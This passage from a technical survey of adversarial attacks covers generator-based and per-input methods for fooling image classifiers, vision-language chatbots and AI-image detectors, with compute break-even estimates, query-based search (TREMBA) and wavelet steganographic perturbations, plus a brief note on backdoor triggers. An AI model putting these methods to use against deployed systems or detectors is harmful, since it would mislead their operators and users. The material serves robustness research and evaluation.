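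The Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) targets the surrogate's attention map, which shows how much each part of an image contributes to the classification. Wang and colleagues describe a generator that maximises the classification loss, the difference between the attention maps of the clean and altered images, and the differences among the maps for several altered versions of the same image. The versions come from different random inputs, much as in NAG, but ADA compares attention maps, whereas NAG compares output probabilities. Different classifiers usually have to rely on the same object to recognise a picture, so drawing attention away from it could mislead many of them. Requiring variety should also stop the generator from settling on one pattern that happens to suit the surrogate.

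Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, argue that the surrogate's training is part of the problem. A label reduces everything in a picture to one category, so a network trained on labels may ignore features that other models use. Their generator, DSVA, uses two vision transformers trained without labels: DINO, which learned by comparing images and better captures overall shape, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches and captures more local texture.

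DSVA minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and altered images. It takes these features from inside the attention blocks, where a transformer computes how much each patch should be influenced by the others, and gives more weight to patches that receive more attention. DINO and MAE contribute equally to the loss. Wu and colleagues expect changes that disrupt both shape and texture to affect more kinds of classifier than changes that disrupt only one.

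Combining DINO and MAE helped. With a bound of 10, DSVA's fooling rate averaged 79.5% over 12 unseen models, compared with 65.1% with DINO alone and 66.4% with MAE alone. The case for self-supervised features is weaker. Wu and colleagues also trained Naseer and colleagues' generator against an ordinary vision transformer that had learned from labels, and its fooling rate averaged 75.6%. This is higher than DSVA's with either self-supervised model alone, and 25 points higher than the same generator's when trained against ResNet-152. But a transformer isn't always the better surrogate. BIA, another cross-domain generator, averaged 53.2% with ResNet-152 and only 26.1% with the transformer.

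### A benchmark of generation-based attacks

In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested seven generation-based attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an L-infinity bound of 16/255. They used four convolutional classifiers, four classifiers that they group as vision transformers, and five defences. Their table lists ResNet-50, the default surrogate, separately and averages the success rates for the other models by group.

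| Attack | ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional classifiers | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| Naseer and colleagues' generator | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
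| ADA | 71.7% | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| FAP | 87.0% | 59.4% | 26.9% | 36.8% | 42.8% |

GE-AdvGAN modifies the gradients that update the generator, using images with randomly altered frequency content. DiffAttack works inside a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into images, and puts more emphasis on hiding its changes. FAP concentrates its perturbation on the frequencies that matter most to many models.

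LTP had the highest average, which supports the idea of attacking mid-level features. It was the best of the seven on three of the four transformers, and DSVA was best on the fourth, the original ViT. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of the loss, because Wang and colleagues don't name the surrogate for each generator, and DSVA is designed to train against two transformers instead of a convolutional network. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DSVA did better on average than every version of Naseer and colleagues' generator, but here it did worse.

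The figures for the defences need particular care because the benchmark's success rate includes mistakes that the model would have made anyway. On the adversarially trained classifier, all seven attacks scored between 38% and 46%, and so did the simplest per-input attacks. Most of these successes are probably mistakes of that kind. On another defence, HGD, success rates ranged from 1.4% for ADA to 97.3% for LTP.

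Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, since a model is unlikely to choose the attacker's class by accident. Wang and colleagues tested three targeted generators, and the best, M3D, had an average success rate of 46.8%. M3D trains its generator with two discriminators and tries to reduce the disagreement between them, so that the perturbation does not depend on the quirks of one. It succeeded on 89.2% of images with VGG-16, 32.5% with ViT, and only 0.2% with the adversarially trained classifier.

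### Generators for vision-language models

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to make vision-language models interpret one picture as another. CLIP's image encoder turns the target picture into an embedding. The generator converts this embedding into a perturbation with an L-infinity bound of 16/255, which the attacker adds to an unrelated photograph. Because the perturbation depends only on the target picture, it should work on many photographs, like a targeted universal perturbation.

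Training needs no labels. Each picture in a batch serves as a target, and the program adds the perturbation for that target to five other pictures from the batch. The loss rewards a close match between each altered picture's embedding and its target's, and penalises similarity between the target and the batch's other altered pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. They then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets, with two extra image classifiers as surrogates to improve transfer.

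The extra surrogates nearly doubled AnyAttack's score in a test against a larger CLIP encoder, from 17.3% to 33.7%. The best earlier attack scored 15.2%. The score was an average of how often a search matched the altered picture with the target's caption. In another test, with 100 target pictures, AnyAttack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini. This test was lenient because it counted a success even if the chatbot rated the target's caption as only partially relevant to the altered picture.

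The attacker also has limited control over the output. *VisInject* (2026), which reuses AnyAttack's published weights, notes that the generator cannot encode a particular phrase for the model to produce. It can only imitate a target picture.

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARK, a newer generator that receives the photograph as well as the target, so it can adapt the perturbation to both. SPARK applies the same network four times, with each pass correcting the previous pass's perturbation. Its training loss compares the altered and target pictures in the middle and final layers of three image encoders. Replacing this loss with one from an existing per-input attack reduced the success rate from 53.4% to 41.6%, which suggests that mid-level features help with these models too.

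The 53.4% is an average over six open vision-language models that SPARK had not trained against. As in Lu and colleagues' tests, a language model judged each attempt by comparing captions. AnyAttack succeeded only 0.4% of the time in the same test. The newer models and stricter measure may partly explain why this differs from AnyAttack's earlier results, and Shahgir and colleagues note that AnyAttack does not use the photograph as an input.

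SPARK's success rate fell to 40.8% on ImageNet classes it had not seen in training, and to 19.9% on ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs. Training it with a bound of 16/255 and then rescaling or clipping its perturbations to 8/255 gave a success rate of at most 5.3%, while training with a bound of 8/255 from the start gave 22.1%.

Making the generator larger didn't improve transfer either. When Shahgir and colleagues gave each of the four passes its own weights, the network grew from 9.8 million to 39.1 million parameters and reached a lower loss on the surrogates. But its success rate on the six unseen models fell from 53.4% to 50.8%, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the surrogates.

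Shahgir and colleagues also tested leading commercial chatbots, using SPARK only as the starting point for a per-input attack with five surrogate encoders. Starting from SPARK's output instead of a random perturbation raised the success rate from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5, and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon. They did not retrain SPARK for the five encoders, so its perturbations were useful beyond the three encoders it was trained on.

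## One forward pass compared with optimising each input

A per-input attack runs a new optimisation for each image, whereas a generator is trained once, in advance, to solve the same problem on average across a whole collection of images. The better choice depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter, how often the task changes and how many failures the attacker can accept.

### Solving the problem on average

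Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the general setting. Someone has to minimise an objective again and again, and each time some part of the problem, the context, is different. In an adversarial attack the context is the original image x, and the objective A(x′; x) is a loss that falls as the altered image x′ becomes a better attack. Per-input optimisation looks for the best x′ for each x separately. Training a generator g with weights θ means solving

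minimise over θ: average over x of A( g(x); x )

*Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) applies the same formula to moving one distribution onto another at the lowest transport cost, and notes that this kind of training needs no solved examples. The ATN loss has this form too. The alternative is regression, in which the generator learns to reproduce solutions that a per-input attack has already found, as Baronov and colleagues did with their stored perturbations. Regression can fail when an image has several good solutions. For example, if the perturbations v and −v both mislead the classifier, a generator trained to reproduce both may learn their average, which is zero. A generator trained on the objective can settle on either perturbation.

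For a given image, g(x) can't do better than the best allowed solution, and the shortfall is called the amortisation gap. Iterative attacks don't find the best solution in practice either, so a generator can still beat a weak attack, as Hamm and Mehra's attack network beat a single gradient step. But an attacker who optimises each image can take more steps on a difficult one, whereas an ordinary generator has only a single pass.

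In return, the generator is fast. In Amos's example of statistical modelling of handwritten digits, a trained network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems about as well as an optimiser did in 8 seconds. Such networks tend to work best when a solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and the contexts are not too varied. An altered photograph for Inception ResNet v2 has far more, at 268,203 values, but a generator may still work because the solutions for different photographs have so much in common, as universal perturbations show.

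### The break-even point

Training pays for itself after N images, where

N = training cost / (cost of optimising one image − cost of one generator pass)

For a rough estimate, suppose that the generator and the target model are the same size, that a forward pass through either costs 1 unit and that a backward pass costs 2. Each step of an iterative attack needs one of each, so a 40-step attack costs 120 units per image. Training an ATN costs 7 units per image:

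- 1 for the target model's output on the original image
- 1 for the ATN's forward pass
- 1 for the target model's output on the altered image
- 2 for the backward pass through the target model
- 2 for the backward pass through the ATN

In the ImageNet experiment, Baluja and Fischer trained each ATN on 128,000 images, which comes to 896,000 units. Each later image saves 120 − 1 = 119 units, so an ATN for one target class pays off after about 7,500 images. The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

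| Assumption | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 40-step attack, equal-sized networks | 7,500 |
| 10-step attack | 30,900 |
| Single gradient step | 448,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner's full search (200,000 steps) | 2 |
| ATN a tenth of the target model's size | 4,600 |
| ATN four times the target model's size | 17,700 |
| Backward pass through the target model costs 1 | 9,700 |
| 27 trial runs to choose the settings | 58,400 |

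The last two rows involve backward passes. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. The target model's weights stay fixed, so both the attack and the ATN's training can skip computing gradients for them.

The trial runs used to choose settings also take compute. Baluja and Fischer don't say how many they needed, but trying three values each of the learning rate, α and β in every combination would take 27 runs, each a quarter as long as a full training run. An attacker who needs many ATNs can reuse the chosen settings, which spreads the compute for the trial runs across all of them. The compute for training still grows with the number of target classes if each class has a separate ATN. Covering 1,000 classes this way would need about 7.5 million images to break even, or 7,500 for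 each class.

The calculation also counts every output as a success. An attacker could check each altered image with one pass through the target model and run the 40-step attack on the failures. At an 88% success rate, about the average for Base-Deconv when it redrew photographs, the compute per image rises from 1 unit to 16.4 and the break-even point rises to about 8,600 images. The same network succeeded only 0.2% of the time on "volcano" as a perturbation ATN. At that rate, checking and repairing takes more compute than optimising every image from the start, so the compute spent on training is never recovered.

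Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, measured break-even points using running time. Their generator, Tricker, redraws AI-made pictures so that a detector labels them real. They tested it on four detectors against MIG and MuMoDIG, two iterative attacks designed for transfer. Tricker took about 13 milliseconds per picture, while the iterative attacks took between 0.37 and 15.78 seconds, depending mostly on how long the detector's gradients took to compute. Training Tricker took a little under two and a half hours on average. The break-even point ranged from 608 pictures for the detector with the slowest gradients to 7,956 for the one with the fastest. These figures exclude time spent choosing settings, and each covers a single detector and a single source of AI-made pictures.

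### Success and image quality

Before the attacks, the detectors in that study recognised about 90% of the AI-made pictures. When each attack had access to the detector, the share fell to 0.7% with Tricker, 1.6% with MIG, 0.4% with MuMoDIG and 2.9% with projected gradient descent. The generator was therefore about as effective as optimising every picture. However, the bounds weren't equal, because Awad and colleagues held the iterative attacks to 16/255 but only penalised Tricker for the average size of its changes, much as β does in an ATN.

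The root-mean-square change to each image averaged 5.74 levels out of 255 for both Tricker and MuMoDIG. Across the four detectors, Tricker's figure ranged from 3.6 to 6.8 and MuMoDIG's from 1.5 to 9.9. On two detectors MuMoDIG succeeded with changes about a quarter the size of Tricker's, and on the other two it needed larger ones. Tricker's image quality was more consistent, which is an advantage for an attacker who can't inspect every picture.

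Iterative attacks usually did better than trained networks in earlier studies that imposed the same hard limit on the size of the change, such as those by Dong and colleagues and Baronov and colleagues. Dong and colleagues' ATN fell furthest behind at tight limits, where a change that only roughly suits the image is less likely to succeed.

### Transfer across families of attack

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred transfer attacks, including the generators already described. The table gives the best success rate in each family, averaged over the same 13 models, at a bound of 16/255.

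| Family | Best untargeted attack | Best targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of gradients | MEF, 77.5% | – |
| Gradients from transformed images | OPS, 91.2% | L2T, 56.6% |
| Altered loss | BFA, 71.6% | CFM, 37.7% |
| Generation-based | LTP, 75.1% | M3D, 46.8% |
| Modified surrogate | DRA, 86.4% | – |
| Several surrogates | MBA, 74.1% | SASD-WS, 42.2% |

OPS, the strongest untargeted attack, optimises each image using gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of it. OPS and the generator LTP both succeeded on about 99% of images against the three convolutional classifiers other than the surrogate. OPS did better against models less similar to the surrogate, averaging 94.8% on the four transformers and 82.0% on the five defences, compared with 78.9% and 52.7% for LTP. For targeted attacks, the best generator, M3D, came second to L2T, ahead of SASD-WS and CFM.

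Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between families can be misleading, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. The benchmark also doesn't compare running times. Many recent attacks improve transfer by computing gradients for many copies of an image, so part of OPS's lead may come from extra computation, which a generator is meant to avoid.

The families also do not cleanly separate amortised attacks from per-input ones. DRA fine-tunes its surrogate before attacking any image, so it too requires computation up front. The benchmark classes DiffAttack as generation-based, but DiffAttack optimises each image inside a diffusion model. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) timed it at 68 seconds per image.

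In the detector study, the generator transferred less well than the iterative attacks. Detectors that the attacker had no access to still recognised an average of 68.0% of AI-made pictures altered by Tricker, compared with 51.1% for MuMoDIG and 45.8% for MIG.

### Optimising inside a generative model

A generative network can also be used with per-input optimisation. Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. The encoder compresses a picture into a short numerical code, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. LTA keeps both networks fixed and adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise a surrogate classifier's loss on the rebuilt picture. At each step it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions of that picture.

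The decoder learned to produce natural pictures, so changes to the code mostly become smooth, low-frequency changes to the picture. Shaar and colleagues expected these to transfer better than the fine noise that pixel-by-pixel attacks produce. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA's success rate averaged 89.9% over nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven other attacks. On the four transformers, the averages were 86.5% and 72.8%. LTA took 38 seconds per image, while the fastest alternative took half a second.

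These results don't come from matched conditions, although the stated bound was 16/255 for LTA. LTA penalises changes beyond the bound but doesn't forbid them. The usual measure of closeness, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is higher for more similar pictures, and a strict limit of 16 levels guarantees at least

20 · log₁₀(255/16) = 24.05 decibels

LTA's pictures averaged 22.3, so many of them must have exceeded the limit. The average was only 18.8 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, where LTA had its largest lead (98.4% against 79.3%). The bound seems to have had little effect, because the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when Shaar and colleagues varied the bound from 4/255 to 32/255.

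The autoencoder itself causes some of the distortion. Passing a picture through it without changing the picture's code lowered the ratio to 26.0 decibels, for much the same reason that ATNs blurred the photographs they redrew. In a small study, eight people judged LTA's pictures to be unmodified 19.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for clean pictures and 57.0% for DiffAttack's. LTA is evidence that a generative model can guide a search towards changes that transfer, but its lead at an equal bound is unknown.

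### Changing the class, the bound or the target model

Once trained, a generator can produce adversarial inputs without access to the target model. This matters most to an attacker who has white-box access for a limited time. The advantage disappears if the attacker never has access and relies on transfer, because a per-input attack can run on the attacker's own surrogate model and needs no more contact with the target than a generator does.

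Per-input optimisation adapts more easily to a new target class or bound, because the attacker edits just one number in the loss or the projection. An ordinary ATN needs retraining for a new class, although Han and colleagues avoided this by giving their generator the class as an input. A tighter bound may also call for retraining, because shrinking the generator's existing perturbations to fit can work much less well, as Shahgir and colleagues found with SPARK.

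If the owner replaces the target model, an attacker who optimises each input can compute gradients on the new model, given access to it. A trained generator must be retrained unless its attacks transfer. ATNs trained against one digit classifier rarely misled a second one with the same architecture, so the owner could defeat most of these attacks by retraining the model from new random weights.

### Why a generator can fail where optimisation succeeds

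One reason is limited capacity. The best perturbation may depend on the image in a complicated way that a network of fixed size can only approximate. According to Amos, a typical cause of failure is that the solution is hard to predict from the context, and amortised methods rarely match the accuracy of standard solvers.

Averaging the loss over images causes a different kind of failure. Suppose one pattern fools the classifier on 90 images out of 100, and another fools it on the remaining 10. If the generator can't tell the two groups apart, the average loss favours the first pattern, and the classifier still labels the 10 images correctly. An optimiser that treats those images separately would find the second pattern. A good average success rate can therefore hide a group of images on which the generator almost always fails.

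A third problem is that a trained network may do worse on unfamiliar images, since training only optimises its results on the images it includes. Tricker usually worked on AI-made pictures from sources it had not trained on, but not always. In the worst case Awad and colleagues report, one detector still recognised an average of 42.6% of the pictures from a new source. An iterative attack is less exposed to this problem because it computes gradients for each picture it alters.

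Training can also fail to find good weights even when they exist. This probably happened to the perturbation ATNs for "volcano", since the same two architectures did far better on the other three classes.

### A failed generator as evidence of robustness

One adversarial image within the bound proves that a model is vulnerable to that change, but a failed search proves much less because a better search might have succeeded. A generator can fail for more reasons than a search on a single input. All three autoencoding ATNs for "volcano" usually succeeded in pushing Inception ResNet v2 towards that class, though perhaps with larger changes than the two perturbation ATNs, which rarely succeeded. Someone who had tried only the perturbation ATNs might have concluded that the model was almost impossible to push towards "volcano".

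Some defences add steps that block or distort the target model's gradients. A generator trained through the target model depends on those gradients, so it may learn nothing, even though adversarial images are easy to find by other means. Huang and Zhang (2019) point out in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* that attacks using approximate gradients have broken such defences.

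Researchers therefore usually measure white-box robustness with several per-input attacks. A common standard is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth uses only the model's output scores, so a defence can't stop it just by blocking gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack at fixed bounds. For a new defence, evaluators also design adaptive attacks that target its mechanism. The measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it.

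Wang and colleagues recommend testing transfer attacks on convolutional networks, transformers and defences, comparing each attack with strong methods from its own family, and reporting how much computation it needs. They found that several newer gradient-based attacks did no better than an older one, VMI-FGSM. They also recommend saving altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because some studies use unrounded pixel values, which these files can't store.

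A generator can still contribute to such a test. Any adversarial image it finds within the bound is as good as one from an optimiser, and it can check a very large number of images with little compute.

### Letting a generator narrow the search

Amos calls a method fully amortised if it never uses the objective after training, and semi-amortised if it combines learning with further optimisation. SPARK is semi-amortised when used as the starting point for a per-input attack. Huang and Zhang's method, TREMBA, also uses the generator to limit where the search can go.

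TREMBA is for an attacker who can see the target model's scores but not its gradients. It has two stages. First, the attacker trains a generator on surrogates. Its encoder turns an image x into a short code z, and its decoder D turns the code into a perturbation

δ = ε · tanh( D(z) )

which always stays within the bound. The attacker then searches for a better code by querying the target model. Each round draws b random codes ν₁, …, ν_b around the current one, queries the model with the perturbation from each, and updates

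z ← z − (η / b) · Σₖ Lₖ · (νₖ − z) / σ²

Lₖ is the attack loss for code νₖ, σ is the spread of the random codes and η is the step size. On average, the update moves z away from codes with a high loss and towards codes with a low one. This method, called natural evolution strategies (NES), is a standard way to estimate a gradient from scores alone. It normally works on the pixels, where most directions are useless. The decoder has learned to produce patterns that mislead the surrogates, so a random change to the code is more likely to help the attack than a random change to the pixels.

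Huang and Zhang tested this on four ImageNet classifiers, with "tench" (a fish) as the target class and a bound of 8/255. They allowed up to 50,000 queries per image. The table shows the average number of queries, adjusted to penalise methods with lower success rates.

| Search method | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES on the pixels | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
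| NES on the pixels, starting from a surrogate attack | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| Code of an ordinary autoencoder (AutoZOOM) | 40,195 | 39,681 | 37,628 | 39,689 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

TREMBA succeeded on 96% to 99% of images. AutoZOOM also searches over a short code, but its autoencoder learned only to reproduce pictures, and it succeeded on at most 32%. A smaller search space is therefore not enough to explain TREMBA's advantage, which must come largely from what its generator learned about attacking the surrogates. TREMBA's perturbations contained visible traces of the target class, such as fish scales. The strongest competing method, which also used gradients from the surrogates, needed 2,262 queries on VGG-19 and more than 6,000 on each of the other networks.

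The search also compensates for some of a generator's inflexibility. A TREMBA generator trained at a perturbation bound of about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, worked without retraining at bounds of 0.02 and 0.04, where it still needed fewer queries than the other methods. However, TREMBA needed a separate generator for each target class.

Models trained to resist adversarial images were harder to attack. On one such ImageNet classifier, TREMBA's untargeted attack succeeded on 49.6% of images, compared with 38.8% for the next best method. Huang and Zhang suspected that the encoder was choosing poor starting codes for these models, so they first improved each code by gradient descent on the surrogate. This cut the average number of queries on the ImageNet model from 5,985 to 4,771, with almost the same success rate. The decoder could evidently produce better perturbations than it did from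 the encoder's original codes, an amortisation gap that a little optimisation could reduce. But on a similar CIFAR-10 model, the extra step nearly doubled the average number of queries, from 2,528 to 4,994, because improving a code for the surrogate doesn't always improve it for the target.

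## Hiding a second image so that a classifier errs

The attacks described so far get their perturbations from a classifier's gradients or scores, or from a surrogate. In *Steganographic universal adversarial perturbations*, Din, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) instead hide a secret image in a cover image, and the classifier tends to mislabel the combined image, called the container. The same secret image works with any cover. The attacker trains no generator and runs no iterative search, and Din and colleagues say the method needs no information about the target model.

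They tested it on four ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16, Inception-V3 and MobileNet-V2, and report fooling ratios of up to 89% with changes that people can't see. This is within the range of 77.8% to 93.7% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached in 2016 by computing a universal perturbation from each target model. But the 89% is a maximum, and the abstract doesn't give the size of the perturbation, so we can't use it to rank the two methods.

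Din and colleagues compute the change in a transform domain, meaning they convert the image into a different set of numbers, alter those numbers and convert back. Several related attacks use a wavelet transform for this.

### A wavelet transform on four pixels

A wavelet transform splits an image into coarse and fine content, much as a Fourier transform does, but each of its coefficients also belongs to a particular place in the image. The simplest version, the Haar transform, works on blocks of two by two pixels. Take a block with 100 and 102 in the top row and 98 and 100 in the bottom row, and call these values a, b, c and d. The transform replaces them with four coefficients:

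| Coefficient | Calculation | Value | Effect on a, b, c, d of adding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (a + b + c + d) / 2 | 200 | +5, +5, +5, +5 |
| Left–right difference | (a − b + c − d) / 2 | −2 | +5, −5, +5, −5 |
| Top–bottom difference | (a + b − c − d) / 2 | 2 | +5, +5, −5, −5 |
| Diagonal difference | (a − b − c + d) / 2 | 0 | +5, −5, −5, +5 |

The "average" is twice the mean, which keeps the arithmetic symmetrical. No information is lost, because the same kind of sum turns the four coefficients back into the four pixels. Adding 10 to the diagonal coefficient gives a block of 105, 97, 93 and 105. Its mean is still 100, so it looks the same from a distance, but it now contains a small checkerboard.

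Applying the transform to every block of a 224 by 224 image produces four 112 by 112 arrays of coefficients, called subbands. The subband of averages is a half-size copy of the image. Transforming this copy gives coarser detail, and each further level describes larger patches of the original.

The Haar transform preserves the L2 norm of a change but not its L-infinity norm, so a pixel can change by more than the limit set on each coefficient. Adding 10 to one coefficient changes each of the four pixels by 5, which is an L2 norm of 10 in both the coefficients and the pixels. Adding 10 to all four coefficients changes the top left pixel by 20 and leaves the other three unchanged.

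### When one secret image gives one perturbation

Write W for the transform and W⁻¹ for its inverse, x for the cover and s for the secret. Let M be an operation that keeps the chosen subbands and sets the others to zero, and α the strength of the embedding. The additive rule adds some of the secret's coefficients to the cover's:

x′ = W⁻¹( Wx + αMWs ) = x + αW⁻¹MWs

The second step works because the transform is linear. The last term doesn't contain x, so it is the same pattern of pixel changes for every cover, and therefore a universal perturbation in the strict sense.

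If M keeps every subband, W⁻¹ and W cancel and the pattern is αs, a faint copy of the secret laid over the cover. The transform is useful only because it lets the attacker treat the subbands differently, for example by adding the secret's fine texture and leaving out its broad shapes.

Clipping breaks the equality slightly. Adding the checkerboard change of +5, −5, −5, +5 to a pure white block gives 255, 250, 250, 255, because pixel values cannot exceed 255, and the mean falls by 2.5 levels. The same embedding therefore produces a different change on very dark or very bright pictures.

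A blending rule mixes the two sets of coefficients instead:

x′ = W⁻¹( Wx + αMW(s − x) )

With blending, the change depends on the cover. Suppose the secret has a diagonal coefficient of 40 at some position and α = 0.25. If the cover's coefficient there is 0, blending raises it by 10. If it is already 40, it doesn't change, and if it is −40, it rises by 20. Setting α to 1 replaces the cover's coefficients with the secret's. Blending also weakens whatever the cover had in those subbands, so the classifier may err because part of the original picture is lost, regardless of what the secret shows.

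*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) blends a second image into training pictures as a trigger. A backdoor attack puts altered pictures into a model's training data so that the model learns to give a certain answer whenever the trigger appears. This attack blends in only the trigger's low-frequency coefficients, which keeps each picture's own fine detail. Blending at a deeper level of the wavelet transform injects only very low frequencies. The cover-dependent change matters less here because the model can learn to recognise the trigger during training. *Crafting Adversarial Perturbations via Transformed Image Component Swapping* (2022) swaps some wavelet components instead of blending them, and reports better transfer to unseen networks than the attacks it was compared with.

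Using the same secret image therefore does not guarantee the same perturbation for every cover. Din and colleagues' attack is universal in that one secret image is used for every cover. It also meets Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a single perturbation, if the embedding is additive, but not if it blends the secret with the cover.

### Optimising the coefficients directly

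An attacker can also use the wavelet transform without hiding any picture. *WaveTransform* (2020) follows the target model's gradient to adjust the wavelet coefficients of each image, where projected gradient descent would adjust the pixels. For a transform like Haar's, the gradient with respect to the coefficients c = Wx is

∇_c J = W ∇ₓJ

which is the wavelet transform of the ordinary pixel gradient. Working on coefficients therefore adds little computation, and it lets the attacker restrict the changes to particular subbands. In other respects this is a white-box, per-input attack, with the usual costs.

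The experiments in *WaveTransform* show that attacks can work in many subbands. Changing only the high-frequency ones cut accuracy to about 1% or less in three of four test settings, but left it at 70.0% in the fourth. Low-frequency changes also misled classifiers with high confidence. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used a finer decomposition, which splits both the average and detail subbands again. It found the significant perturbations mostly in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, so the finest detail is not necessarily the best place to embed a secret image.

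### Trying a hundred watermarks on each image

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*, also hide a picture, but choose a different one for each cover image. They call the hidden picture a watermark, although nobody needs to read it afterwards. Earlier that year, Yahya, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Targeted Attacks Using Transform-Domain Adversarial Examples*, embedded a specially designed watermark in MNIST digits. Two of these researchers also worked on the attack of Din and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues object that it is unclear how to make such a watermark, and use ordinary photographs instead.

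For each colour, they apply a three-level wavelet transform to the cover and a one-level transform to the watermark. If w is a coefficient from the watermark's average subband and S is the embedding strength, the four matching coefficients of the cover change as follows:

- average: + S·w
- horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail: − S·w each

In a single Haar block, adding 10 to the average coefficient and subtracting 10 from each of the three detail coefficients darkens the top left pixel by 10 and brightens the other three pixels by 10. At deeper levels, the same pattern covers larger squares. The formula uses only the watermark's average subband, so the watermark's fine detail has no effect.

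The strengths are 0.02 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.01 for blue. Xiang and colleagues chose this ratio from a standard formula for how much each colour contributes to perceived brightness, to keep the brightness balanced. The choice is odd because it changes green the most, and green is the colour the eye is most sensitive to. By the same formula, a grey watermark changes the brightness almost 30% more than if the same total strength were split equally among the three colours.

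The program then draws 100 of 10,000 watermarks at random, embeds one in the cover and checks the target model's label for the result. If the label hasn't changed, it embeds the same watermark again, and if that also fails, it moves on to the next. It stops when the label changes or when it has tried all 100 watermarks, which takes about 200 queries. The attacker needs the model's outputs but not its weights or gradients.

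Xiang and colleagues took both the cover images and the watermarks from the CIFAR-10 test set. The attack succeeded on an average of 95.47% of images across eight convolutional classifiers, taking 1.17 seconds per image. It succeeded on only 66.66% of images against a vision transformer and took 4.69 seconds per image, presumably because it had to try more watermarks.

The embedding rule is additive, so each watermark on its own is a universal perturbation, apart from clipping. But the 95.47% is no measure of how well any one of them works. Suppose that every watermark had the same chance p of misleading the model on every image, independently of the others. With 100 attempts, the share of images with at least one success would be

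1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

and this reaches 95.47% when p is only about 3%. The real average is probably higher, because some images are easy to mislead with almost anything and use up few attempts. Still, under these assumptions an attacker who had to choose one watermark for all images would succeed on about 3% of them. Din and colleagues' 89% is for a single secret image, so it is a much stronger result than a similar percentage from the watermark attack.

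Their second version uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. It multiplies the watermark's coefficients by S and adds them to all of the cover's coefficients. This transform is also linear, so by the cancellation above the result is a faint copy of the watermark laid over the cover. Xiang and colleagues tried this with half the strength and up to ten embeddings, and found no settings that worked efficiently. A plain overlay may be a poor attack, and the wavelet version may succeed because it treats the subbands unevenly. But the two versions also differed in strength, which could also explain the result.

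### Whether the hidden picture matters

A container can mislead a classifier for reasons unrelated to the picture hidden in it. The change made by embedding may be large, or it may fall in subbands to which the classifier is sensitive. In the watermark attack, the embedding rule also imposes its own pattern on every block.

Xiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the photographs with 10,000 white images to which they had added Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution). The success rates fell, but not by much:

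| Target model | Photographs as watermarks | Noise on white as watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| VGG19 | 89.8% | 83.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 93.7% | 87.9% |
| ResNet18 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| ResNet50 | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 95.0% | 90.2% |
| MobileNet | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.7% | 93.4% |
| Average of the eight | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| Vision transformer | 66.7% | 53.3% |

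The paper reports 80.79% for DenseNet121 with noise and an overall average of 88.82%. However, its results for the ten image classes average 90.16% on DenseNet121. This report uses that value, which raises the overall average to 90.0% and reduces the advantage of photographs from the published 6.65 percentage points to about 5.5.

Most of the attack's success on these eight models therefore doesn't depend on hiding a recognisable picture. Xiang and colleagues take the remaining difference as a sign that the choice of watermark matters. The difference may have more to do with the variety of the watermarks than with their content. The average subband of a white image is nearly uniform, so all the noise watermarks add almost the same regular grid to the cover, which makes a hundred attempts with them less useful than a hundred with different photographs.

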